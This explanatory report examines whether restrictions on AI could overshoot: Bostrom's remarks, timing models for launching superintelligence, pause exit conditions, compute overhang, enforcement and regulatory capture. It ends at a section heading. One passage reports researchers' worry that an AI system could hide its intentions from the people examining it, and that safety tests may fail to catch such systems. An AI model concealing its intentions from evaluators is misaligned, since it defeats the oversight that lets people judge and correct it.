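# Could a backlash against AI go too far? Pauses that become bans, captured regulators and a taboo on AI optimism

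## What the worry is and where it came from

Most people who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence think society is doing too little about them. They ask for a pause in training the largest models, a regulator that can block a release, or a treaty. Some of them also worry that restrictions will go too far. A pause could harden into a ban, a regulator could keep adding rules or fall under the influence of the firms it oversees, and disapproval of AI could become so widespread that few people would dare to argue for building it. The world would then forgo, among other things, superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and whatever it might do for medicine, for prosperity or against other disasters.

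The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in a video interview released on 10 November 2023 by UnHerd (2023), a British online magazine. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a centre for research on threats to civilisation, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had helped found the modern debate about AI risk. The interviewer, Florence Read, questioned him about extinction, surveillance and the uses of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a running commentary on AI, quoted the relevant passage at length in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. By his estimate, existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) took up roughly the first 80% of the conversation, and the remarks about going too far came after that.

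### What Bostrom said in 2023

Bostrom started from the view that it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI, because every path to a really great future eventually runs through machine superintelligence. He described superintelligence as a dangerous portal.

He also thought people were still not worried enough, though by late 2023 he wanted only slightly more concern than there already was. For decades, by his rough count, 10,000 people had been building AI while about five thought about how to control it if the builders succeeded, but that neglect had ended by then.

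The speed of the change troubled Bostrom. He used the word "permafrost" for a situation in which nobody ever develops advanced AI, and he thought it unlikely, though less unlikely than six or twelve months earlier. He reasoned that if public and official attitudes shifted as much in each of the next few years as they had in the previous one, the world would end up with something like a permanent ban. Extending one unusual year in a straight line is a weak basis for a forecast, and Bostrom offered it only as a reason to start worrying.

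He also imagined a social route to the same outcome. AI might become so stigmatised that it would be "impossible for anybody to say anything positive about it". Existing AI tools could then help entrench the taboo on future AI through surveillance, propaganda and censorship. He compared public alarm to a stampede and to a wrecking ball that nobody can steer precisely. He imagined people eventually agreeing to wait a thousand years, and doubted that civilisation would stay on track for that long.

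That doubt rests on an argument about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose that advanced synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% chance of ending humanity (an illustrative figure, not Bostrom's). If they arrive in that order, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If superintelligence comes first and then protects against the other two, the chance is 90%. But if haste raised the risk from superintelligence to about 27%, the two orders would be equally dangerous. Bostrom allowed for this when he said that people need some time to prepare.

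The argument also assumes that AI would lower the other risks. Mowshowitz agreed that superintelligence could do so, but expected less capable AI systems to raise them. A commenter on his post objected that most of the other risks can be addressed without AI, for example through settlements beyond Earth, so only the extra protection that AI adds should count in its favour.

### From a caveat to a recantation

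Read asked Bostrom whether he regretted his focus on risk, and he said yes. He explained that risk had received too little attention for decades but no longer did, so there was less need to add to the alarm. But he then repeated that there should still be more concern.

Bostrom's "yes" circulated without the rest of his answer. Jordan Chase-Young posted a transcript on social media with an introduction that began "FINALLY" and said Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to it with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", a title that the investor Peter Thiel had given him. Louis Anslow, another commentator, wrote that Bostrom had broken ranks. The subheading of The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* described an "about-face", although the article reported that Bostrom still found concern too low and a prohibition unlikely. Mowshowitz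 called Chase-Young's introduction highly misleading but did not call it a lie, which seems fair, since Bostrom did express regret. UnHerd's own title, about how AI will lead to tyranny, distorted the interview in the opposite direction.

The rest of Bostrom's record shows little sign of a conversion. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had already considered whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. In another interview, *La fin du travail humain est le but implicite de l'IA*, the Belgian newspaper L'Echo introduced him as a signatory of most of the open letters for regulation or a pause who also insisted on AI's extraordinary benefits. His view that too much caution had become likely enough to mention was new in November 2023.

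The same thing happened again in 2026, with somewhat more reason. Bostrom had written a working paper on the best timing for superintelligence from the standpoint of people now alive, and he defended it in an interview with Steven Levy of *Wired*. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, he called himself a "fretful optimist" and said he was irked by some arguments of the "doomers", as those who expect AI to destroy humanity are usually called. He responded to the title of a recent book co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, as people always have. In Brazil, Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026) said that the godfather of the doomers was now heading the opposite way, but added that the paper does not recommend launching superintelligence at once.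 A podcast episode from the same month, The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), was billed with the claim that he favours continuing to build AI "even at the risk of annihilation".

Those are stronger words about what is lost by not building than he used in 2023, but he was not withdrawing his warnings. In Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, a Swiss interview from the summer of 2026, he said that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, remained far from solved and that the risk was considerable. He also called for a regulatory framework that keeps evolving and much more European investment in AI.

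Bostrom's 2026 interviews are mostly about whether AI is worth its risks, rather than whether society will overreact to them. He did mention a backlash in Gulan Media's *Frontier AI Models Are Starting to Become Situationally Aware* (2026), where the interviewer asked for the strongest moral reason not to take the interests of advanced AI systems seriously. Bostrom thought that people should take them seriously. Pressed for the least weak reason against, he suggested, among others, that doing so might provoke a backlash that could slow or halt the field, but he did not predict a permanent halt.

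### Three ways it could end

Two of the feared outcomes, the ban and the stigma, appear in Bostrom's 2023 remarks. A third, a regulator that goes wrong, comes from arguments about regulation. People who talk of a backlash going too far often mean all three, but any one could happen without the others.

A lasting ban exists when a government or treaty forbids some kind of AI development and nobody lifts the prohibition. It may begin as a moratorium, which is a pause imposed by law, official order or agreement. Whether the pause becomes a lasting ban depends largely on whether it has an exit condition (a stated test for ending it) or a sunset clause (a provision that ends the rule on a set date unless legislators renew it). Under a de facto ban, the rules permit the activity on paper, but nobody can satisfy them in practice. The evidence on this fear comes mainly from the history of other moratoria,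 including how long they lasted, who had the power to end them, and whether anyone used that power.

A regulator can fail through capture, when it comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public, or through a ratchet, when it gains powers in a crisis and does not fully give them up afterwards. A ratchet tightens restrictions on everyone, but capture need not mean more restriction. A captured agency might be easy on the largest AI companies and hard on anyone who tries to compete with them. Mowshowitz also feared rules that take away the usefulness of ordinary AI products while work on the most powerful models goes on at full speed, and noted that some opponents of restriction lobby for this combination. Testing these fears requires agency records showing, for example, how long approvals take, which applicants get them and who lobbied for each rule.

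An orthodoxy exists when a view is so dominant that people face social penalties for disagreeing, even if no law forbids it. A technology's unpopularity is not enough to establish one, because people can sincerely dislike the technology and still let others praise it. The telling sign would be preference falsification, where people misstate their beliefs in public because of social pressure. An ordinary opinion poll cannot detect this, so researchers would have to compare what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names, or document what happened to dissenters.

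Each of the three could help cause another. If praising AI carries a stigma, a legislator who thinks a pause has served its purpose has good reason to keep quiet, and the pause continues. A long ban scatters the engineers and companies that would have defended the technology, and leaves the public with no new benefits to weigh against its fears. A regulator whose staff and budget exist because of a restriction has a motive to find reasons for keeping it. An agency captured by AI companies, by contrast, would presumably resist a ban, since a ban would ruin those companies. But if the public noticed the capture, its anger could make a ban more popular.

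### When a restriction overshoots

In this report, overshoot means restriction or hostility that continues after its stated purpose is met or after it begins to do more harm than good. These two conditions call for different kinds of judgement.

We can partly judge whether a restriction has outlived its purpose by reading the documents that set it out. Suppose a government halts the training of very large models until independent laboratories can test them for a specific danger. If the laboratories develop the test, the models pass and the halt stays in force, most observers could agree that it has gone too far, whatever they think of AI. But many rules state their purpose vaguely ("until it is safe"), so nobody can show that it has been met. Hostility to AI usually has no stated purpose, so we can judge a stigma only by weighing its harms against its benefits.

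That comparison depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Suppose both sides agree that a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units, that keeping a given restriction for another year would be a loss of 1 unit, and that the extra year would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of its present value. Someone who puts that chance at 10% expects the year to prevent a loss of 10 units (a tenth of 10%, times 1,000) and wants to keep the rule. Someone who puts it at 0.1% expects to prevent a loss of only a tenth of a unit and concludes that the rule goes too far. The break-even point is a chance of 1%. Further study of the rule would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about the chance of catastrophe and not about the rule's effects.

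Real estimates differ by at least that much. According to We Demain's *Comment l’IA pourrait-elle provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The article in The Daily Beast treated the danger from superintelligence as purely theoretical, a science-fiction trope. On that view, a restriction justified only by that danger goes too far from the start.

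People also disagree because their values differ. Bostrom told Gulan Media that those who give priority to people alive today should probably want superintelligence sooner, while those who give future generations equal weight might favour more patience. Mowshowitz would take a risk of more than 2% to avoid a world that never builds human-like machine minds, but not one anywhere near 50%. He reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it plausible that waiting is the greater danger, and said he strongly disagreed. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long known for its warnings about AI, would consider never building it a catastrophe, but he thinks underreaction is by far the more likely error.

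Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, objected to judging society's response on a single scale from too little to too much. In a reply that Mowshowitz quoted, he expected society to make both errors at once, taking dramatic measures that help little while failing to take simple ones that would help more. If he is right, the test for overshoot is better applied to each restriction than to society's response as a whole.

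### What people are against

Restrictions and hostility also have different targets. Some people oppose superintelligence, which does not yet exist. Yudkowsky, for example, argued in *Time* in 2023 that a pause was not enough and that developers must shut the work down. He feared loss of control and extinction, and someone could share those fears while using a chatbot every day.

Opposition to everyday AI products starts with what people have already experienced. In May, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a complaint on his weblog about automated channels that exist only to make money and AI summaries that sellers pass off as the books themselves. He also recommended an essay by the journalist Nilay Patel on why the public dislikes AI even as use of ChatGPT climbs. People can evidently dislike AI and still use it heavily, so a bad poll doesn't necessarily mean a ban is coming.

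A third, more local kind of opposition is to data centres. Residents may object to the noise or the demand for electricity without having any view on machine intelligence. Still, a campaign that blocks enough data centres could slow superintelligence more than a petition against it would. A ban on superintelligence, meanwhile, might leave every existing chatbot running.

The press presents all of this as one backlash, though its forms and targets vary. In Qureshi (2026), an introduction to a podcast recorded in June, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes a backlash that ranges from political organising to violence. Bostrom's image of a stampede suggests that warnings about AI risk set much of it off. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes that. In remarks that Willison reproduced in August 2026, he agreed that the public views AI negatively but attributed this mainly to decades-old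 distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Amodei has an interest in the answer because he issues such warnings himself. But if he is even partly right, toning down discussion of extinction would do little to reduce opposition to chatbots and data centres.

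## Why a temporary pause might not end

Many people who call for a pause in AI development say that work should resume once it is safe. Bostrom fears it might never resume. To judge whether a pause has gone on too long, we need some idea of how long it should have lasted. Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

### How long a pause should last

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first. In his simplest timing model, people can already build superintelligence and only have to choose when to launch it. A failed launch kills everyone. After a successful one, medicine becomes so good that people of every age die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now. For people alive today, the wait that gives the longest expected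 life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the wait in years, ln is the natural logarithm and p₀ is the chance of catastrophe from launching today. The yearly death rate without superintelligence is m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 because the average person has roughly 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, the death rate drops to m₁, or 1/1400, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The rate at which safety research reduces the danger is r. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives an r of about 0.105. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

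With these values, (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is about 5.37. For someone who puts today's risk at 20%, multiplying 5.37 by 0.2 gives 1.07, and dividing the natural logarithm of that (0.071) by r gives a best wait of about 0.7 years, or eight months. The best wait is 9.4 years at an initial risk of 50% and 13.8 years at 80%. If three people agreed about everything except the initial risk, a ten-year pause would be more than nine years too long for the one who starts at 20%, about right for the one at 50%, and almost four years too short for the one at 80%.

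In effect, the formula weighs a lower chance of a failed launch, which would kill everyone, against the deaths that occur during the wait. Each year of research cuts the remaining risk by 10%, so at a risk of 50% another year removes about 5 percentage points. During that year each person has a 2.5% chance of dying, but half of those who die would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting is better. As the risk shrinks, each year of research removes fewer percentage points, and the gain from another year equals the loss once the risk is down to about 19%. That threshold does not depend on the starting risk, so on this model even a person who begins at 80% should launch once the risk falls to about 19%.

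We can also use the model to work out what a pause of the wrong length would cost. If the launch comes after t years, expected remaining life is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The rest counts the years lived after it by those who survive both the wait and the launch. The table gives the results in years of life.

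| Risk if launched today | Launch today | Launch after ten years | Launch at the best time | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,023 | 1,121 | 40 |
| 50% | 700 | 909 | 910 | 40 |
| 80% | 280 | 795 | 818 | 40 |

The person at 20% would lose about 9% of their life expectancy from a ten-year pause, which is less than the person at 50% or 80% would lose by launching today. A pause that never ends would remove nearly all of the life expectancy in every row. On these assumptions, whether a pause ends at all matters far more than whether it runs several years over.

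In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which change a good deal with the assumptions. If people value each year of life 3% less for every year they must wait for it, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. Slower safety research has a larger effect. With the same discount and a risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is 29 years if the risk starts at 50% and 76 years if it starts at 80%. A pause that long would look permanent to many of the people living under it, even though it would be the right length on those assumptions.

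The right length could also change during the pause. Bostrom gives the example of a medical breakthrough that people confidently expect to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die while waiting, and it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years. If other dangers grew instead, the best pause would be shorter.

The timing of a pause also matters. In his more elaborate models, researchers learn the most about safety just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because they can study that system directly. The best pause therefore usually starts at that point and lasts months or a few years. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If a pause came much earlier, researchers could spend years making slow progress, and the public could become less willing to stop again later.

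All these calculations count only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom instead counted everyone who might ever live, and argued that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Even a delay that long would use up only a small part of a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it.

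Many readers of the forum version disliked the person-affecting assumption. Jan Kulveit objected that counting life-years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to live happily and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the assumption as correct, only as one part of a more plausible view. Another reader altered the simple model so that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. This lengthened the eight-month wait at 20% to 11 years, so even a fairly modest concern for them is enough to make the ten-year pause a reasonable choice rather than a mistake.

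The 2003 argument also has weak points. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, pointed out in 2023 that it depends on treating people alive today as replaceable and on assuming that a civilisation delayed by a million years would be just as valuable as ours. If human values are fragile enough for a slightly misdesigned AI to destroy them, he argued, a million years of cultural and biological change might destroy them too.

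### Three routes to an indefinite pause

Barnett argued against an indefinite pause, which he defined as legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he thought one might not stay brief. By the arithmetic above, a pause that lasts more than ten years has not necessarily gone too far, so the lack of an end date is the more worrying part of his definition.

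He described three ways such a pause could come about. Governments might write it into law because they feared AI in general, as many have done with human cloning. They might announce a temporary halt and then extend it, as Germany did with a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011. Or they might regulate advanced AI so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban.

An outright ban deliberately has no end date. The other two routes are closer to what Bostrom fears, because the people who start down them may expect AI development to continue. His list of ways a pause could fail includes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" and one that governments extend indefinitely without ever making it permanent. Some explanations for how this could happen do not require anyone to want a ban.

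### Why the launch day keeps moving

Even if everyone agreed on a launch date, they might still put the launch off for ever, as Bostrom describes in a footnote. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. His example is a swimmer who has resolved to go in and then balks at the cold water. He says a constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50% per minute, which is absurd for any other decision.

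Under a simple hyperbolic discounting rule, a benefit or harm of size A that is due in D days has a present value of A/(1 + D). A launch might cause 10 units of harm on the day itself, through danger and disruption, and bring 15 units of benefit a day later. Ten days ahead, its value is −10/11 + 15/12, or about +0.34, so people schedule it. On the day, its value is −10 + 15/2, or −2.5. Launching tomorrow instead has a value of −10/2 + 15/3, or 0, so people put it off. The next day the calculation is the same, and they put it off again.

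This reversal would not occur under exponential discounting, where each day of delay reduces value by the same fraction. The ratio of downsides to benefits would stay the same as the launch date approached, so a launch that looked worthwhile ten days ahead would still look worthwhile on the day.

Bostrom offers the idea that hyperbolic discounting could prolong a pause only as a theoretical possibility, and it is speculative as an account of how governments would behave. Hyperbolic discounting would also make a pause hard to begin. A pause costs companies money at once, while any gain in safety comes later, so the same people who would put off a launch might first have put off the pause. The bias favours whatever is already happening, which at present is AI development, so it would begin to prolong a pause only after governments had overcome it to start one.

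A commenter on the forum version suspected that Bostrom's timing model contained a similar trap, in which a best wait of three years today would still be three years when people repeated the calculation a year later. If research reduced the risk on schedule, the starting risk would be lower by then and the remaining wait exactly one year shorter. But if a year of research left the estimated risk at 50% and everyone still expected the following year to go better, the formula would again give a wait of 9.4 years, and this could happen every year.

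Bostrom also describes how a delay could become endless even if everyone's preferences are consistent. People who are old or seriously ill have the most to gain from an early launch, since they may not live to see a late one. Suppose the officials who control the decision are always healthy and middle-aged, and each would personally do best by waiting 30 years. Thirty years later, those officials have retired, and their successors, also healthy and middle-aged, would rather wait too.

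That story depends on who holds power. The presidents of the United States and China are both over seventy, outside the age group Bostrom had in mind. Leaders also care about their grandchildren and their reputations. A leader who approves a launch that goes wrong will be blamed for it, whereas nobody can identify the people an earlier launch would have saved. I think this difference in blame is a more likely cause of delay than the officials' own life expectancy, though both explanations are conjecture.

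### Conditions that nobody can show are met

A written exit condition could prevent this drift, because officials would have to lift the pause once developers had met it. Barnett objected that developers might never be able to meet it. He saw no way to strictly prove that a new AI system is safe. Many researchers worry that a system could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Barnett doubted that developers could meet a standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system.

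Bostrom's simple model illustrates how the length of a pause depends on the wording of the condition for ending it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it drops to 1% after about 37 years and to 0.1% after about 59, but it never reaches zero. A government that demanded a risk below 1% would impose a pause lasting decades. If it demanded certainty, the pause would never end, even though research kept reducing the risk.

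Safety tests might not settle the matter either. In one of his later models, Bostrom supposes that a system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing catastrophe. If nobody changes the system between tests, it has about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row if its risk is 10%, and about an 11% chance if its risk is 20%. Ten straight passes would therefore only about triple the odds people had given to the lower risk over the higher one. Bostrom notes that such tests are better at exposing terrible systems than at telling fairly risky ones apart.

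He therefore prefers a policy that responds to evidence over any fixed delay. Developers would launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones. This could end a pause without proof of safety, but only if officials had decided beforehand how much risk to accept, and an elected government seems very unlikely to publish that number.

The campaign group PauseAI has answered Bostrom's worry directly. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it accepts that a pause could last too long and proposes stating clearly when development should resume. The pause would have no set length and would continue until people broadly agreed that they knew how to develop the most advanced AI safely. The group wants this agreement to be democratic as well as technical. It also says that work should resume when building "provably safe AI" becomes possible.

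Consensus and proof are different tests. Engineers can agree that an aircraft is safe enough to fly without proving that it will never crash, and a mathematical proof of safety might fail to persuade voters. Barnett's objection applies in full if PauseAI means proof, but if it means consensus, its pause could end the way many other safety disputes do.

A fixed limit on AI capability can become stricter every year without anyone voting to tighten it. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems such as medical image classifiers and let regulators approve some training runs so that safety research could continue. But one of its thresholds covers any general model that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Developers passed that level long ago, and much smaller models can now do what GPT-4 did. A threshold that covered only frontier models in 2023 would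 now cover a large part of the ordinary software business.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is narrower, calling for a prohibition only on developing superintelligence. The text, as reproduced in the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* from its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, sets two conditions for lifting the ban. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead.

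The Statement's two conditions, public support and scientific consensus, don't require proof, so they are easier to meet than the stricter reading of PauseAI's proposal. Officials could measure public support with a referendum or repeated polls. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, since someone has to decide which scientists count and how many dissenters are too many. A body that decides this could prolong the ban by raising the standard. The Statement also says that the ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold. Read strictly, this forbids governments from lifting the ban early but doesn't require them to lift it once the conditions are met.

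The statement is only a few dozen words long, and its supporters could reasonably leave such details to a treaty. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* treated it as a call to wait. The statement is more definite about ending than the treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Bostrom describes that treaty as unlimited in duration, although he adds that they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

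PauseAI contrasts its own plan with the Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months. With a fixed period, everyone knows when the pause must be debated again, but it can easily run out before anyone has solved the safety problem. A pause that lasts until a condition is met avoids that error but is more likely to become very long. Legislators could combine the approaches by setting a condition and also requiring a new vote every few years. Officials who wanted to continue the pause would then have to act to keep it in place.

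### New reasons to continue

A pause could also create new arguments for extending it. One is compute overhang, the computing power that builds up unused during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in AI abilities afterwards. PauseAI quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, doubled about every two and a half years. If that rate continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a 20-year one.

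Barnett argued that the overhang, usually raised as an objection to starting a pause, could also keep a pause from ending. If everyone can see that lifting the restriction will release a dangerous jump, governments will hesitate to lift it, and the jump will grow as chips improve. After ten years they may fear a 16-fold jump, and by waiting they may end up facing a 256-fold one.

Regulators could break this loop by raising the permitted amount of computing in steps. Doubling it every six months, for instance, could release a 16-fold backlog over two years. AI would still advance faster in those two years than it would have without a pause, but each step would give researchers a chance to find problems. PauseAI, which doubts that an overhang is likely, would also restrict relevant improvements in computing so that less of a backlog formed. However, restricting hardware would require control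 over a much larger industry and would give chipmakers a reason to fight the pause too.

The other new source of support would be people with different aims, who Barnett warned might hijack a pause. Even if engineers had solved the safety problem, workers who expected AI to take their jobs would have reason to oppose ending the pause. So would people who objected to AI on moral grounds or generally preferred life as it is. These objections could sustain a restriction that began with a fear of extinction.

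The coalition behind the Statement on Superintelligence is broad enough that a temporary pause could plausibly become permanent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right. The Future of Life Institute listed national security, extinction and the loss of jobs, freedom, dignity and human control among the concerns behind the statement. A technical advance might persuade a computer scientist that superintelligence was controllable, but it would not address the concerns of a signatory who cared mainly about dignity or employment.

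Still, "hijacking" is a loaded word for what might be ordinary democratic politics. The Statement made public support a condition for lifting the ban from the start. If voters understood that superintelligence was safe and still refused it to keep their jobs, the ban would not have outlived its stated purpose. It could still do more harm than good, the other kind of overshoot, but critics would have to persuade voters of that. The charge of hijacking is stronger against a law whose only stated purpose is safety and which then stays in place for reasons its sponsors never put to a vote.

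### Who would have to end it

The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who pauses. Bostrom compares three cases and finds the risk smallest when one company leads its competitors and uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. No official has to lift this pause. It ends when a rival catches up, unless the rival agrees to stop too.

A pause by the leading company alone may be too short to help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that has to keep risk below a fixed ceiling and still finish before the company's lead runs out. For the class of pauses it considers, either not pausing or using the whole lead is always at least as good as any pause in between. In one of its scenarios, even a pause that began immediately would need 35.5 months of safety learning, while the lead allows only 12. Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months. A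 company in that position could not pause long enough alone and would need its rivals, or a government, to hold everyone back.

A government moratorium can outlast its usefulness. Bostrom thinks that a great deal depends on how it came about. He sees a greater risk that it will last too long if it follows a mass movement that has stigmatised the very idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it as a practical measure, which they can later drop on practical grounds. He considers safety standards better in theory than an outright moratorium, but doubts that regulators could write the criteria precisely enough, so it would again be unclear when the restrictions should end.

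He thinks an international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Under a national moratorium, work can continue abroad, and progress there gives the pausing country a reason to reconsider. Most of what makes a worldwide ban effective also makes it hard to end. Strict enforcement leaves nowhere to demonstrate that the danger has passed or that the benefits are real, while loose enforcement might leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states.

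Bostrom suggests an intermediate arrangement. If the United States and China were about equally advanced as dangerous systems approached, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest computing centres were idle. This would give safety researchers more time than a single company could by pausing alone, without creating a permanent authority over all AI development. But the two rivals would have to trust each other's inspections when they had the most to gain from cheating.

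### What could break a pause

The main reason to doubt that a pause would last for ever is that competition among several companies or countries would probably force a decision. Bostrom makes this point in the same footnote where he describes endless postponement. He worries more about a world in which one actor dominates, or in which an international body has wide discretion over when the pause ends.

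Barnett, too, doubted that a pause could hold without extraordinary enforcement. He compared it to governments' efforts to end tax havens, which have failed for years because a country gains so much by attracting money with low taxes. A country would gain far more from advanced AI, and he thought that one that developed it alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

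Falling costs would increase the temptation to break a pause. In 2023 Barnett estimated that people might eventually be able to train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost roughly $1 million at the time. He noted that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, a decline at that pace would cancel the increase in about nine years. Better algorithms would shorten that time. He concluded that governments would plausibly need a worldwide police state to keep a pause going for more than a few decades.

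Barnett predicted that governments would tend to extend a pause but struggle to enforce it. Both can be true, because a law can stay in force long after it has stopped working. Countries that obeyed the pause would then lose the benefits of AI while others kept developing it with less care.

PauseAI thinks enforcement is feasible without anything so drastic. Training the largest models takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that are hard to hide, and a few countries control the supply of chips. The group proposes to track chip sales and punish countries that break the treaty, with economic sanctions first and military force in extreme cases. It expects secret groups without a state behind them to need at least a decade longer than the big companies to train a human-level system. If PauseAI is right, defection is less likely to undermine a pause, but also less likely to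 end one that would otherwise become permanent.

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could go wrong. Permanence is one, and others include bad regulation, military secrecy, recession, political violence and a stronger control apparatus. One commenter on the forum version called the list "mostly just strawmen", arguing that several items, such as countries cheating or work moving underground, describe a failure to achieve a real pause and do not show that racing ahead would be safer. The commenter also argued that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having created a global tyranny, and that a proper pause would cover chips and algorithms as well, so there would be no overhang.

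Some of this criticism is fair. A pause that fails because a rival cheats is a poor example of overshoot, and Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of the failures are. But campaigners cannot ensure that governments adopt the well-designed version of their policy. PauseAI expects a political compromise and admits that the result might be worse than no pause. Anyone who dismisses every pause that developers evade, or that leaves out hardware, as not a real pause is assuming that governments will get the hard parts right.

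The same commenter replied that no realistic global pause would have a fixed length, and that it would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Neither PauseAI's conditions nor the Statement's include the second possibility. Accepting the risk would let people end a pause without proof of safety, but it would still require worldwide agreement, which a single powerful country could withhold indefinitely if it preferred to wait.

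## How regulators could be captured or keep tightening

PauseAI would let regulators approve some training runs, and many milder proposals for governing AI also depend on an agency that can say yes or no. Such an agency could be captured, or it could keep tightening its rules. Critics of AI regulation often treat these risks as one problem, although a remedy for one can make the other worse. For instance, an agency that refuses to listen to companies is harder to capture, but it may write rules that nobody can follow.

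### How an industry captures its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a small group with a lot at stake will outbid a large public with little at stake per person. Suppose a rule gives five companies $50 million each and costs 300 million consumers $1 each. The country loses $50 million overall, but each company would gain by spending anything up to $50 million to get the rule, while hardly any consumer would take the time to fight it over $1. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938, and occupational licensing, which helps people already in a trade keep newcomers out.

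Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the role of sincere campaigners in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists wanted liquor shops to close on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same because their legal competitors would lose a day's trade. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the two groups never had to meet. A company can therefore profit from a safety rule even when the rule is good and its supporters are sincere.

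Later scholars widened the idea of capture to include cases where an industry gets rules weakened. In 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues defined it in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying alone doesn't meet that definition, and neither does a bad law that no company asked for.

Business influence on regulators is easier to document than capture. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses had requested, but not in the direction other commenters had. This might be capture, or the businesses might have known more about the subject.

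An AI regulator would find it especially hard to manage without the industry's knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI changes quickly, that companies understand it better than officials do, and that a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn for help to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the advice they give.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator could fall under the influence of AI companies, but also of groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry. The second case is closer to what Bostrom fears, since a profession that expected AI to replace it might want the regulator to block AI altogether.

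### Why emergency powers can outlast the emergency

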